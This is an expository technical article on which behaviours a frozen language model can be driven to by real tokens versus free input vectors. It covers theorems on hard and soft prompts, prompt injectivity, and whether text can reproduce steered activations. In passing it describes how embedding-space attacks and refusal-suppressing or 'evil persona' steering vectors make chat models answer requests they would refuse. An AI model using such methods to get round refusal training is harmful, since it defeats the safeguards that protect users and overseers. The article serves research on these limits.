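# What a language model can be made to do by free input vectors and by real tokens

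## Tokens, input vectors and what "reachable" means

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and produces a probability for every possible next fragment. It produces a reply by repeatedly adding a fragment to the text and running again. Users steer the reply through the prompt, the text that comes before it, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The network computes with vectors, which are lists of real numbers, so it must first convert text into vectors. Anyone who has a copy of the model can skip that conversion and feed in vectors that match no text.

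Free vectors can make a frozen model produce almost any output, but the effect usually disappears when a researcher replaces each vector with the nearest real word or word fragment. Perhaps no text could produce the same effect, or perhaps a suitable text exists but nearest-word replacement is a poor way to find it. The difference matters for safety because most people who use a deployed model can send it only text.

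### From text to vectors

The conversion starts with tokenization, which cuts text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) illustrates the options with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into characters gives 36 tokens, and splitting it into words gives 7. Using characters makes sequences very long, while using whole words requires a very large vocabulary and can't represent words outside it. Current models therefore use pieces of words, such as "ing" or "pre", along with common whole words and single characters, so they can represent any word. Each token has a number, its token ID.

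Most models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so one text always gives one token sequence. But other token sequences can decode to the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cat" with a space in front, which could be a single token, or a space and "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. The tokenizer never produces them, but models still perform fairly well on them. In the paper's tests on 20 benchmarks, three instruction-tuned models given randomly chosen splits kept between 73.1% and 93.4% of their usual performance on average. So a person who can choose token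 IDs directly has more inputs available than a person who can only type.

The model then looks up each token in the embedding table, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. If W is the table and v is a token's ID, the lookup returns the column e = W[:, v]. Many models then add a vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence, and pass the sum to the first layer.

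From there on, the model doesn't use the token IDs. A transformer, the network design behind these models, multiplies each incoming vector by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value; the query, for instance, is q = W_q e + b_q. Inner products between queries and keys then determine how much of each value flows to each position. This arithmetic works for any vector of the right length, whether or not it came from the table. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network given arbitrary vectors still returns a probability distribution over real next tokens. But training on text used only vectors from the table, so the network's output for any other vector is whatever the trained weights happen to produce.

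### Hard prompts, soft prompts and rounding

A hard prompt is a sequence of real tokens, so its vectors come straight from the embedding table. A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen input vectors, called soft tokens. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) froze a language model and trained a short run of vectors at every layer. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) simplified this method to prompt tuning, which trains vectors only at the input layer.

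The training is ordinary gradient descent with an unusual choice of what to adjust. Write P for the soft prompt, X for the vectors of the user's text, and y for the desired output. The network runs on P followed by X and assigns y some probability, and the loss L is the negative logarithm of that probability. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives through a network, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in P. The optimizer then moves P a small step against the gradient:

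P ← P − α ∇_P L

Here α is the step size. Lester and colleagues repeated such steps 30,000 times for each task, starting either from random numbers or from the table vectors of real words, while the model's weights stayed fixed. In the largest model they used, which has 11 billion weights, each soft token has 4,096 adjustable numbers, so a prompt of five soft tokens has 20,480.

A hard prompt does not allow this, because there is no small step from one token to another. Moving a token's vector a little way along the gradient gives a vector that matches no token in the vocabulary. A search over real tokens can use the gradient to help choose which swap to try, but it still has to test that swap.

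Rounding is the obvious way to turn a soft prompt into real tokens. It replaces each vector of the prompt with the nearest token's vector, and papers call this projection. "Nearest" can mean the smallest straight-line distance or, as in *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), the highest dot product. The two rules can pick different tokens when token vectors differ in length. Under either rule, a whole region of vector space normally rounds to each token. Khashabi and colleagues prove that, outside degenerate cases, infinitely many continuous prompts round to the same text. A soft token's position within its region may greatly affect the network's output, and rounding discards that position. Experiments on trained prompts confirm that rounding often makes them work much worse.

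### What a prompt can reach

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea of reachability from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how an input signal can bring a system to a desired state. The model starts from a fixed text, and a controller may put up to k tokens in front of it. An output is in the reachable set if some choice of those tokens makes the model generate it. The paper excludes the trivial case in which the controller writes the output into the sequence itself. It also assumes greedy decoding, where the model always emits its most probable next token, so each prompt has one result. A 2026 survey, *When control meets large language models*, uses essentially the same definition.

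The definition carries over to vectors and to behaviors more general than a single output. Fix the model, the text that follows the prompt, and greedy decoding. Then there are two sets for each length n:

- Hₙ is the set of behaviors that some hard prompt of n tokens produces.
- Sₙ is the set of behaviors that some soft prompt of n soft tokens produces.

Every behavior in Hₙ is also in Sₙ. If a token sequence v₁, …, vₙ produces a behavior, then soft tokens set to the table vectors W[:, v₁], …, W[:, vₙ] produce it too, because the first layer receives the same numbers and so every later layer computes the same thing. This shows that Sₙ is at least as large as Hₙ, but not that it is larger.

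Li and Liang place this inclusion in a chain of increasing expressive power: discrete prompts, then free vectors at the input, then free vectors at every layer. When GPT-2 generated restaurant descriptions from tables, ten free input vectors scored 62.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, against 69.7 for full prefix-tuning. They conclude that the input-only score is an upper bound on what discrete prompt search could achieve. This is slightly too strong, because the inclusion only shows that the best discrete prompt can do no better than the best free input vectors of the same length, and gradient descent may not have found those vectors. The inclusion also doesn't rule out that a text of 200 tokens could do something that no ten free vectors can.

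The number of hard prompts of any given length is finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Soft prompts form a continuum, but the output text is made of tokens in both cases. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for measuring how controllable generative models are, gives this discrete output as one reason why standard tools from control theory do not transfer. Those tools estimate reachable sets as continuous regions, which are too large to be useful when the set of outputs is countable.

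### Three gaps in one toy model

Suppose a model has only four tokens, with vectors (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1). It averages its input vectors and gives the target output only if the average is within 0.25 of (0.7, 0.5).

A single soft token succeeds when set to the target point, (0.7, 0.5). The nearest real token, (1, 0), is 0.58 away, so the rounded prompt fails. This drop in effect is the rounding loss. The other three tokens are farther away, so no one-token hard prompt works. When soft and hard prompts are both limited to one token, the target output is therefore in the existence gap, meaning that a soft prompt can reach it but no permitted text can.

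If texts can have two tokens, the prompt (1,0), (0,1) averages to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.2 from the target point, and it succeeds. This closes the existence gap, but rounding the single soft token still fails. A working text can therefore exist even when rounding fails.

Making a soft prompt longer does not fix the problem by itself. Two soft tokens both set to (0.7, 0.5) solve the task, but they round to (1,0), (1,0), which fails. The soft tokens (1.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9) have the same average and also solve the task, and they round to the text that works. Both soft prompts minimize the loss, so gradient descent does not favor the one that rounds to a working text. Someone who only rounded the first solution would miss a working text of the same length. The search gap consists of behaviors like this one, which some hard prompt reaches but the available search methods fail to find.

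The size of the existence gap depends on how exact the match has to be. If the tolerance shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15, the shortest text that works has five tokens, three copies of (1,0) and two of (0,1). At 0.10, no text of any length works, because every average of the four tokens lies within the diamond that has them as its corners, and the closest point of that diamond is 0.14 from the target. Real transformers do far more than average their input vectors, so this geometry does not carry over to them, but the dependence on length and tolerance does.

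A true existence gap is difficult to demonstrate in a real network because it requires ruling out every text. Genewein and colleagues demonstrated one in small networks trained to predict flips of coins with random bias. They looked for a prefix of length six that would turn the network into an ideal predictor for a coin with bias 0.2. With two possible tokens, there are only 64 hard prefixes of that length, and they tried them all. None reached ideal performance, but a prefix of six soft tokens did.

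Some arithmetic suggests why. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor for coins of unknown bias gives heads a probability of (h+1)/(n+2). Six flips give 0.125 with no heads and 0.25 with one, so no six-flip prefix gives 0.2. Eight flips with one head give exactly 0.2, but new flips would still shift the estimate, and they would shift it less after a longer prefix. Genewein and colleagues show that for an ideal predictor, a long enough hard prefix always exists when the target is a single task from the training distribution. So in the ideal case, the gap at six tokens exists because the prefix is too short. Neither hard nor soft prefixes reached the ideal when the target was a half-and-half mixture of a coin with bias 0.2 and one with bias 0.8. For soft prefixes, this is evidence but not proof that none can, since nobody can try every vector.

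Trying every possible prompt is infeasible for models of ordinary size. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that deciding whether a suitable hard prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, when the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. Checking a proposed prompt is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case where one exists. This is a worst-case result, proved by building a transformer that encodes a logic puzzle, so it does not establish how hard the search is for a particular deployed model.

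A successful search proves that an output is reachable, but a failed search may have missed a prompt that works. Bhargava and colleagues started from Wikipedia passages and found prompts of at most ten tokens that made the correct next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. They treat this figure as a lower bound because some of the remaining cases may also be reachable.

### Three kinds of target

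What counts as success also varies between studies, and a gap for one kind of target need not be a gap for another.

The clearest target is an exact output string, because under greedy decoding the model either produces it or does not. A single different token counts as failure. Bhargava and colleagues define reachability this way, and Yu and colleagues prove a version of their hardness result for this kind of target.

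Safety work usually aims at a general behavior, such as answering a harmful request instead of refusing it. A vast number of replies would count, so there are more ways to succeed. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) use an embedding-space attack, which optimizes a soft prompt to produce output that training was meant to prevent. They keep the weights frozen and put no limit on how far the vectors may move. Gradient descent needs a specific target, so they optimize for a short affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is" and let the model continue from there. This opening is only a proxy for the behavior, because a model can produce it and then write nonsense. Schwinn and colleagues also warn that counting refusal phrases can mistake failed attacks for successes and successful ones for failures, so they score how toxic each reply is as well.

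The strictest of the three targets is an exact internal state, where the prompt must reproduce the vector of activations, or intermediate numbers, that some layer computes. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask whether any text can reproduce the activations that result when an experimenter adds a vector directly inside the network. They frame this as a question of surjectivity, or whether every such state has at least one prompt that leads to it. Because prompts are countable and activation space is continuous, most points in that space correspond to no prompt.

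A text can produce the target output without reaching a particular internal state. In the toy model, the internal state is the average, and no text brings it to exactly (0.7, 0.5). The text (1,0), (0,1) brings it to (0.5, 0.5), and the model still gives the target output.

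## What theorems say about soft and hard prompts

A proof can cover all texts at once, which no search on a model of ordinary size can do. But some of the available proofs describe what happens at text lengths that nobody can specify, and others concern a network built for the proof.

### The counting bound

Under deterministic decoding, each prompt gives one output. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ prompts of n tokens, so those prompts yield at most Vⁿ different outputs. This limit holds regardless of the model's size or training.

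The bound is easier to apply in bits. Choosing one of V tokens takes log₂ V bits, which is 16.97 for the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models. A string of 150 characters drawn at random from the 94 letters, digits and punctuation marks of a standard English keyboard carries 983 bits, because each character carries log₂ 94 = 6.55. Dividing 983 by 16.97 gives 57.9, so a typical string of this kind needs at least 58 hard tokens. A random string of 400 characters carries 2,622 bits and needs at least 155.

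The word "typical" is necessary because a count covers the strings as a group and doesn't show that any particular string needs a long prompt. A prompt of a few words may well get a model to write the letter "a" 150 times. But prompts of 57 tokens can produce at most one in 64,000 of all 150-character strings, so a string drawn at random very probably needs a longer prompt. The bound is generous because it includes token sequences that the tokenizer never produces.

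In exact arithmetic, counting the possible prompts puts no limit on soft prompts, because there are infinitely many vectors. Computers store each number with finitely many bits, so there is a limit in practice, but it is much higher than for hard prompts. A soft token made of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many as a hard token. Only experiments can show how much of this capacity a network turns into text.

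### Copying gets around the bound

Suppose a model copies text on request, so that the prompt "Repeat this exactly:" followed by a string produces that string. The vocabulary has a token for each of the 94 characters, so a 150-character string takes up at most 150 tokens of the prompt. The shortest working prompt for a typical string of this length therefore has at least 58 tokens and at most 150 plus those in the instruction. For a single string, the counting bound limits how short the prompt can be, but it does not rule out any string.

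If the string consists of random tokens instead of random characters, a hard prompt usually can't be much shorter than one that includes the string and tells the model to copy it. A typical sequence of 400 random tokens needs a prompt of at least 400 tokens, and copying uses 400 plus the instruction.

The argument depends on the model copying the string it is given, and nobody has proved that a particular trained model copies every string. A model trained to refuse certain requests might also refuse to repeat certain texts. Anyone can test a given string by asking the model to repeat it, and one success proves that the string is reachable. So for a model that copies well, an existence gap for exact strings depends on the length limit. If hard prompts are limited to ten tokens, they can't produce most 150-character strings, and a soft prompt that produced one of those would be evidence of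 a gap. Raising the limit to 200 tokens removes the gap because the hard prompt can then include the string itself.

Yu and colleagues extend the count to models that sample their output at random. Such a model gives almost every string some small probability, so they count an answer as solved only if its loss, the negative natural logarithm of its probability, is at most some number α. With α = ln 2, for example, the answer must have a probability of at least one half. The probabilities of all answers to one prompt add up to at most 1, so no more than e^α answers can meet the standard. With T tokens in the vocabulary there are T^L answers of L tokens, and at most (T+1)^m prompts of up to m tokens. Some answer is therefore out of reach whenever

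T^L > e^α (T+1)^m

Their Proposition 5.6 applies this to answers of L tokens and prompts of at most cL^d tokens, where d is less than 1, so the prompt limit grows more slowly than the answer. With c = 10, d = 1/2 and α = ln 2, there is some answer at every length from 115 tokens upward that no allowed prompt can produce. For 115-token answers, the prompt limit is 107 tokens. The 115-token threshold does not depend on the network.

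The same count also limits overfitting. People often choose a prompt because it works on a set of examples, but it may fail on new ones. Because hard prompts of a given length are finite in number, Yu and colleagues can bound the difference between the success rates on the chosen examples and on new ones for all such prompts at once. The bound is loose. For prompts of up to 20 tokens from the Llama 3 vocabulary, their formula requires about 199,000 examples to keep the difference below ten percentage points with 95% confidence. The bound has no direct counterpart for soft prompts, because the proof relies on the number of prompts being finite.

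### What long contexts do to a prompt

The other limits Yu and colleagues prove come from how attention averages. At each position, the network gives every token so far a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. In a fixed model with a fixed vocabulary, all scores lie between −s and s for some number s. A block of h tokens in a context of m tokens can then get at most e^(2s) × h/m of the total weight. If h stays the same and m grows, that share shrinks toward zero. In their proofs, Yu and colleagues trace this dilution through all the layers of a transformer.

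Theorem 5.4 concerns prompts that are much shorter than the answer, again at most cL^d tokens with d below 1. As the model works through the answer, the answer's tokens fill the context, and the prompt makes up less and less of it. Yu and colleagues prove that, for any chosen amount, adding such a prompt changes the average loss per token by less than that amount if the answer is long enough. They conclude that a short prompt does little for a long task that the model cannot already solve.

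A short prompt can still change what a model writes. The loss in the theorem is measured on one fixed answer, and the model is given the correct earlier tokens at every step. Suppose that answer is a long French reply to an English question. Without any instruction, the first few French words are improbable, but after them the model will probably continue in French. The instruction "Answer in French" makes the opening far more probable and the rest only slightly more so. The model now writes in French, but the average loss per token has hardly changed. Attacks that aim for an opening such as "Sure, here is" rely on the same effect, so the theorem does little to rule them out.

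Theorem 5.7 shows that after a long enough prompt, the model gives any particular answer almost the same probability for two queries that have the same length and the same last token. The last tokens must match because each layer also passes a position's own vector forward without averaging it with the others. In the proof, the difference in loss between the two queries is at most proportional to (L+1)(q+L)/m, where q, L and m are the lengths of the query, the answer and the prompt. For a short query with an answer of 100 tokens, the prompt must therefore be much longer than 10,000 tokens before the theorem guarantees anything. If N such queries need N different answers, the average loss after a long enough prompt is at least about ln N, which is the loss from guessing among the N answers with equal probability.

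Theorem 5.2 is stronger in one respect, because it rules out a task for hard prompts instead of only setting a minimum length. In this task, the same prompt must work for two different queries of equal length, x and z. The required answer to x is a long text y followed by a token a, and the answer to z is the same y followed by a different token b. When the model predicts the last token, its context consists of the prompt, the query and y. If the prompt and y are both long, the query is a tiny part of the context, so the model's probabilities are nearly the same in both cases, and it can't strongly favor a after x and b after z.

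There are finitely many remaining short prompts, and each works for only finitely many choices of y, so Yu and colleagues can pick a long y for which they all fail. So no transformer of the kind they define can solve every version of this two-query task, even if each answer needs a probability of only about 55%. They state the theorem for prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers, but the proof never uses that limit, so it rules out longer prompts as well.

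All three theorems hold for any transformer of the general design that Yu and colleagues define, trained or not. But none gives the length at which the effect sets in for an actual model, and that length could be very large. If attention scores range from −10 to 10, the factor e^(2s) is about 485 million. A single token with the top score can then receive half of the attention even when 485 million others have the lowest score. In principle, the same dilution prevents a model from copying a long enough string, because changing the string's first character hardly alters the probabilities for the first token of the copy. Strings of 150 or 400 characters are too short for this to be an obstacle.

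The theorems also concern probabilities, whereas reachability under greedy decoding depends on which token is most probable. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the probabilities can decide which one is chosen. So in exact arithmetic, dilution alone does not make an output unreachable. On real hardware, rounding errors eventually exceed such differences.

Yu and colleagues also ran a small experiment on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, using four models with 7 billion to 120 billion weights. The instruction "Please provide a strict proof step by step" did not change the number of problems solved at the first attempt, which ranged from 12 for the smallest model to 59 for the largest. It did tend to move the first mistake later in the answer, as one would expect if a short prompt mainly affects the beginning. A hint condensed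 from the problem's own solution, about a tenth as long as the answer, raised the scores to 42 and 84. When all 90 hints were placed before every problem, the scores were 30 and 77.

These results fit the theory but barely test it. The single hint stated the main idea of the solution, which would help in a prompt of any length. The collection of 90 hints was only about nine times as long as an answer, while Theorem 5.7 applies only when the prompt's length grows faster than the square of the answer's length. All four models also did better with 90 hints than with none, so the long prompt had not kept them from using the question. Yu and colleagues attribute the lost points to hints meant for other problems.

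### Which of these limits are specific to hard prompts

Yu and colleagues present their results as limits that hard prompts have and soft prompts lack. Their proofs support this only in part.

The count in Proposition 5.6 needs a finite set of prompts, so it limits hard prompts but not soft ones, apart from the much higher ceiling that number formats put on soft prompts. The proofs of Theorems 5.4 and 5.7 instead rely on a cap on the size of the input vectors, which keeps the attention scores within a range, and never use the fact that the vocabulary is finite. A finite embedding table provides such a cap, but so does any rule that keeps soft tokens below a fixed size. Under such a rule, a short soft prompt also loses influence over a long answer, and a very long one also leaves the query little influence.

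Theorem 5.2 can be extended to soft prompts whose vectors stay below a fixed size. Its proof counts the short prompts, but this step can be replaced. The lemma behind Theorem 5.4 implies that everything before y, including the prompt and the query, loses influence as y gets longer. A long enough y therefore hides the difference between the two queries for all prompts up to a given length.

Soft tokens of unlimited size could still escape this constraint in the networks that Yu and colleagues define, because larger vectors can produce larger attention scores. This should not work in most current language models, which rescale each vector to a standard size before the attention step, so a huge soft token gains little from its size.

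Of the four results, only the counting bound depends on hard prompts being made of discrete tokens, and it is also the one that copying gets around for single strings.

Yu and colleagues remark that their negative results do not contradict earlier positive theorems about prompting, because the settings differ. Some of the earlier theorems allow free input vectors, and others concern transformers with a specially designed structure. Comparing the two groups of theorems therefore does not measure the gap between soft and hard prompts. Measuring it would require results of both kinds for the same network and task.

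### Universal approximation with free vectors

The positive results for soft prompts are usually universal approximation theorems. They show that prompts can make a frozen network approximate any function in some broad class. For every such function and every tolerance, some prompt brings the network's output within that tolerance of the function's value for all inputs in a bounded region. The inputs and outputs are vectors of real numbers, not text.

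Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a frozen transformer can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, given the right trainable prefix vectors in its attention layers. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) report in their survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, that one attention head is enough and that the number of layers grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. They also point out that the proof comes with no experiments and does not show that training could find the prefix. Petrov, Torr and Bibi's theorem relies on particular model weights, so it does not cover an arbitrary trained model, despite the word "pretrained" in the title. Training is not guaranteed to produce those weights or even come close.

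A simpler case shows why free vectors are so powerful. Ma, Xu and Cai (2025), in *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers*, study a transformer with a single attention layer. Its context consists of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and it has to compute a function of a query x. If certain blocks of the weight matrices are zero and others are invertible, the output reduces to

y₁σ(x₁·x) + y₂σ(x₂·x) + … + yₙσ(xₙ·x)

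apart from some fixed matrices. Here σ is the activation function, which the network applies to each score in place of softmax. This is also the formula for an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer and n neurons. Each context vector acts as one neuron, with xᵢ as its input weights and yᵢ as its output weight. Such networks can approximate any continuous function if they have enough neurons, so the frozen transformer can do so too if the context is long enough. Ma and colleagues prove the same for softmax with some extra work.

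Ma and colleagues' result covers every one-layer network with the required pattern of zeros, so nobody has to design the other weights for the task. But training does not normally produce that pattern, and they say it is uncertain how well their assumption holds in practice.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) removes the need for special weights. It uses one softmax attention layer with random, untrained weights. Soft prompts make this layer imitate the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical statistical method. Given a function's values at n points, the method estimates its value at a new point as a weighted average of the known values, with nearer points counting for more. Softmax attention also computes a weighted average, with exponential weights, so each soft token can represent one known point.

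For each soft token pᵢ, Hsu and Lai set up a system of linear equations. If the inputs have k dimensions, k equations fix how the token's attention score depends on the query, one sets a constant offset in the score, and one makes the token contribute the right function value. The system has a solution whenever the k + 2 rows of its matrix are linearly independent, which is true of random Gaussian weights with probability 1. Raising the constant offset by β multiplies the weight of all the soft tokens by e^β, which makes the query's attention to itself negligible.

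More accuracy requires both more soft tokens and larger ones. For a function with bounded slope on a two-dimensional surface, the squared error with n soft tokens falls roughly as 1/√n, and the size of the tokens may grow as √n. Reducing the squared error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many tokens, each up to ten times as large. Wider networks can use smaller soft tokens.

Of these approximation theorems, this one comes closest to covering a given model, because you can check its condition on the actual weights, random or trained, of any network with this design. The design is still far from a language model, since it has one layer with one attention head and computes a single number from a single query vector. A soft token, being a free vector, can satisfy all k + 2 equations in the proof exactly, but a hard token has to come from a fixed list, and normally no token on the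 list satisfies them.

### Approximation with a finite vocabulary

Ma and colleagues also consider context vectors that must come from a finite vocabulary. In their one-layer network, each context vector acts as a neuron, so a finite vocabulary gives only finitely many distinct neurons. A longer context can repeat these neurons but cannot add new ones. The output is therefore always a combination of the same few functions, and some continuous functions are at least a fixed distance from every such combination. For softmax, they instead show that the number of times the output can cross zero has an upper limit that does not depend on context length, so the network cannot imitate a function that crosses zero more often.

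Free vectors can make the same one-layer network approximate every continuous function, but for some functions no prompt of any length made of vocabulary tokens exists that can do so. The four-token toy model has the same kind of obstacle at its tightest tolerance.

However, the proof assumes that the network has no information about token positions. If a position vector P(j) is added to the token at position j, the token v acts as the neuron v + P(j). The same token then acts as a different neuron at each position, so a longer context adds new neurons. Ma and colleagues prove that universal approximation is possible again if these sums come arbitrarily close to every point of the space, and if the vocabulary allows the output weights 0, 1, −1 and √2.

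Their proof builds the context one position at a time. To imitate a neuron with input weights w and output weight 0.5, for example, the procedure checks at each position whether some token plus the position vector lies close enough to w. If so, it uses that token. If not, it inserts a token with output weight 0, which has no effect. It stops once it has found enough matching positions to build up the output weight. Six tokens with output weight √2 and eight with output weight −1 add up to 0.485, and longer combinations come as close to 0.5 as desired. The procedure then repeats these steps for the next neuron.

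The theorem sets no limit on the length of a text built like this, so the text could be extremely long, and most of its tokens might do nothing. The theorem also requires infinitely many different position vectors. Ma and colleagues relax one condition for particular activation functions. With an exponential activation, the sums only have to fill out a small region around one point. Their main positive results concern a class of one-layer networks with suitably chosen position vectors, not a given trained model, and do not cover softmax or the relative and rotary position methods that many current models use.

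The choice of activation also explains why this result is compatible with the dilution theorems. The network of Ma and colleagues adds up the tokens' contributions, so a useful token keeps its full effect however many others surround it. Softmax averages the contributions instead, so each extra token can reduce the share of the others.

### Hard prompts as programs

Hard prompts can be just as powerful as soft prompts in a network designed to respond to them. Yu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a fixed set of queries and answers up to a fixed length. They assign a different code, made of real tokens, to every possible set of answers, and use a transformer that has memorized which answers belong to which code. The prompt only has to contain the code for the desired answers. Finding a working prompt for a network that wasn't designed this way is a separate problem, which is NP-hard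 in the worst case.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, prove the much more general result that hard prompting is Turing-complete. They construct a single transformer of finite size that can be prompted to compute any function a computer can compute. Each function has a finite prompt that works for inputs of any length. The prompt does not depend on the input, so it can't simply list the answers.

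The prompt acts as a program. Qiu and colleagues define a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions are to move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or stop. Such a machine can compute anything that a computer can, and its instructions can be written in a small fixed vocabulary. The transformer reads the instructions from the prompt and carries them out, recording each step in its output so that it can work out the state of the tapes at any time. This intermediate text is essential, because earlier work had shown that transformers that answer immediately can't even decide whether the number of ones in an input is odd. A task that takes an ordinary multi-tape machine t steps takes the transformer at most on the order of t log t steps.

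This is consistent with the counting bound. A program that prints a random string must contain enough information to specify it, so its prompt must be long. A short prompt can handle infinitely many inputs only because the answers follow a rule.

Dilution does not apply either, because Qiu and colleagues replace softmax with hardmax. Hardmax gives all the weight to the token with the highest score, so one instruction in the prompt can keep its full influence after millions of steps. They also assume exact arithmetic, and the number of bits their transformer needs grows with the logarithm of the length of the input and the computation. A trained language model has softmax attention and fixed precision, and its training does not guarantee that it contains such an interpreter. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable network can perform general computation from discrete tokens, but not which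 behaviors a hard prompt can reach in a particular trained model.

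## Whether text can reproduce an altered internal state

### Adding a vector inside the network

A soft prompt changes only what enters the first layer. Activation steering changes the model's intermediate numbers while it runs. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its result to it. To steer the model, an experimenter chooses a layer and adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a number λ, to the residual stream there:

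r̃ᵢ = rᵢ + λv

Here rᵢ is the activation the layer would otherwise have at position i, and r̃ᵢ is the steered one. The experimenter usually steers the activations at every position, including positions in the reply as the model writes it.

The vector is often a difference of means. The experimenter runs two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one set's average from the other's. Subtracting the harmful-minus-harmless vector from the activations makes many chat models answer requests they would normally refuse. Other vectors change a model's persona or the language of its replies.

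A soft prompt occupies its own positions in the sequence and affects other positions only through attention, which depends on the model's weights. Steering shifts the internal state at every position directly, without going through attention. A steered state may therefore be one that no input, whether tokens or free vectors, can produce.

### Different texts give different states

The claim that text cannot reproduce steered states builds on a theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that, with probability 1, a language model is injective, meaning that no two prompts give the same activation at the last token. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth activation functions and randomly drawn initial weights, and it covers any finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps.

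For two prompts s and s′, consider the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights Θ:

h(Θ) = ‖r(s; Θ) − r(s′; Θ)‖²

This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. For example, one attention head can pick out the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of landing in the set where the function is zero. Gradient descent steps do not collapse a region with volume onto a set without any, so training preserves the result.

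The same team compared the last-token states of about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no pair with the same state, counting two states as the same if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, and it can't hold for all prompts on actual hardware. A state in Llama-3.1-8B holds at most 65,536 bits. Texts of 3,863 tokens fit easily in the model's context, and there are more of them than possible states, so some must share a state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested large samples of prompts and found no collisions at full precision or with 8-bit activations, and a small number with 4-bit activations.

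Injectivity also makes it possible to recover text from states. The state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so a search can try vocabulary tokens at the first position until one gives the observed state, keep that token, and move to the next position. Nikolaou and colleagues call this algorithm SipIt. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. SipIt needs the activations at every position, which a user with text-only access does not have.

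### Why a steered state matches no text

Prompts are countable (they can be listed one after another) and activation space is continuous, so most points in that space match no prompt. Mishra and colleagues call these points holes and prove three theorems about whether steering moves activations to them.

Theorem 4.2 covers random steering vectors. If the weights and the vector are both drawn from distributions with a density, a steered activation at any position of one prompt has zero probability of equaling the natural activation at any position of another. When the vector acts at a single layer, a counting argument proves this. The two activations can be equal only if the scaled vector λv equals one of countably many differences between natural activations, and a random vector almost surely equals none of them.

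The counting argument does not cover the vectors people use in practice, because these are made from natural states. Suppose that each contrasting set contained one prompt, x or y, so that v = r(x) − r(y). Adding v to the final state of y would give exactly r(x), which the prompt x produces. Theorem 4.4 therefore requires at least two prompts in each set, and the proof also assumes that their lengths and tokens vary. Under these conditions, adding a difference-of-means vector almost surely never makes one prompt's state equal the natural state of a different prompt. The proof follows the injectivity proof. The vector is itself a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is enough to find one choice of weights for which the steered and natural states differ.

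Taken literally, one of these assumptions fails for chat models. It requires that no position hold the same token in every prompt of a set, but chat templates put the same markers around every user message. This can probably be fixed, because in the part of the proof that compares last tokens, subtracting one set's average from the other's cancels any endings the two sets share.

An experimenter can always choose a steering vector v so that the steered state at one position equals a natural state of some other prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.5 that the two runs almost surely differ again at the next position. To reproduce the whole steered run, a text would have to match it at every position.

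### Attempts to find a matching text

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching texts in three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from their natural activations. It failed at the first token on steered activations for every model and prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced a state close to the steered one.

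This test is narrow because the first position has only one candidate state per vocabulary token, and SipIt searches only for text as long as the original prompt. The failure shows that these candidates do not match, but it is only weak evidence about longer texts.

When Mishra and colleagues forced the search to accept the nearest token at each position, it usually returned the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. For example, one prompt was a request for advice on getting ahead in a career quickly, and the steered model recommended sabotaging colleagues. The search returned the same prompt, which produced ordinary advice about goals and skills without steering.

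Some geometry helps explain why the original comes back. Let d be the difference between the state that another token would give and the state of the original token. The steered state is at distance ‖λv‖ from the original and ‖λv − d‖ from the alternative, so the alternative is nearer only if

2λ(v · d) > ‖d‖²

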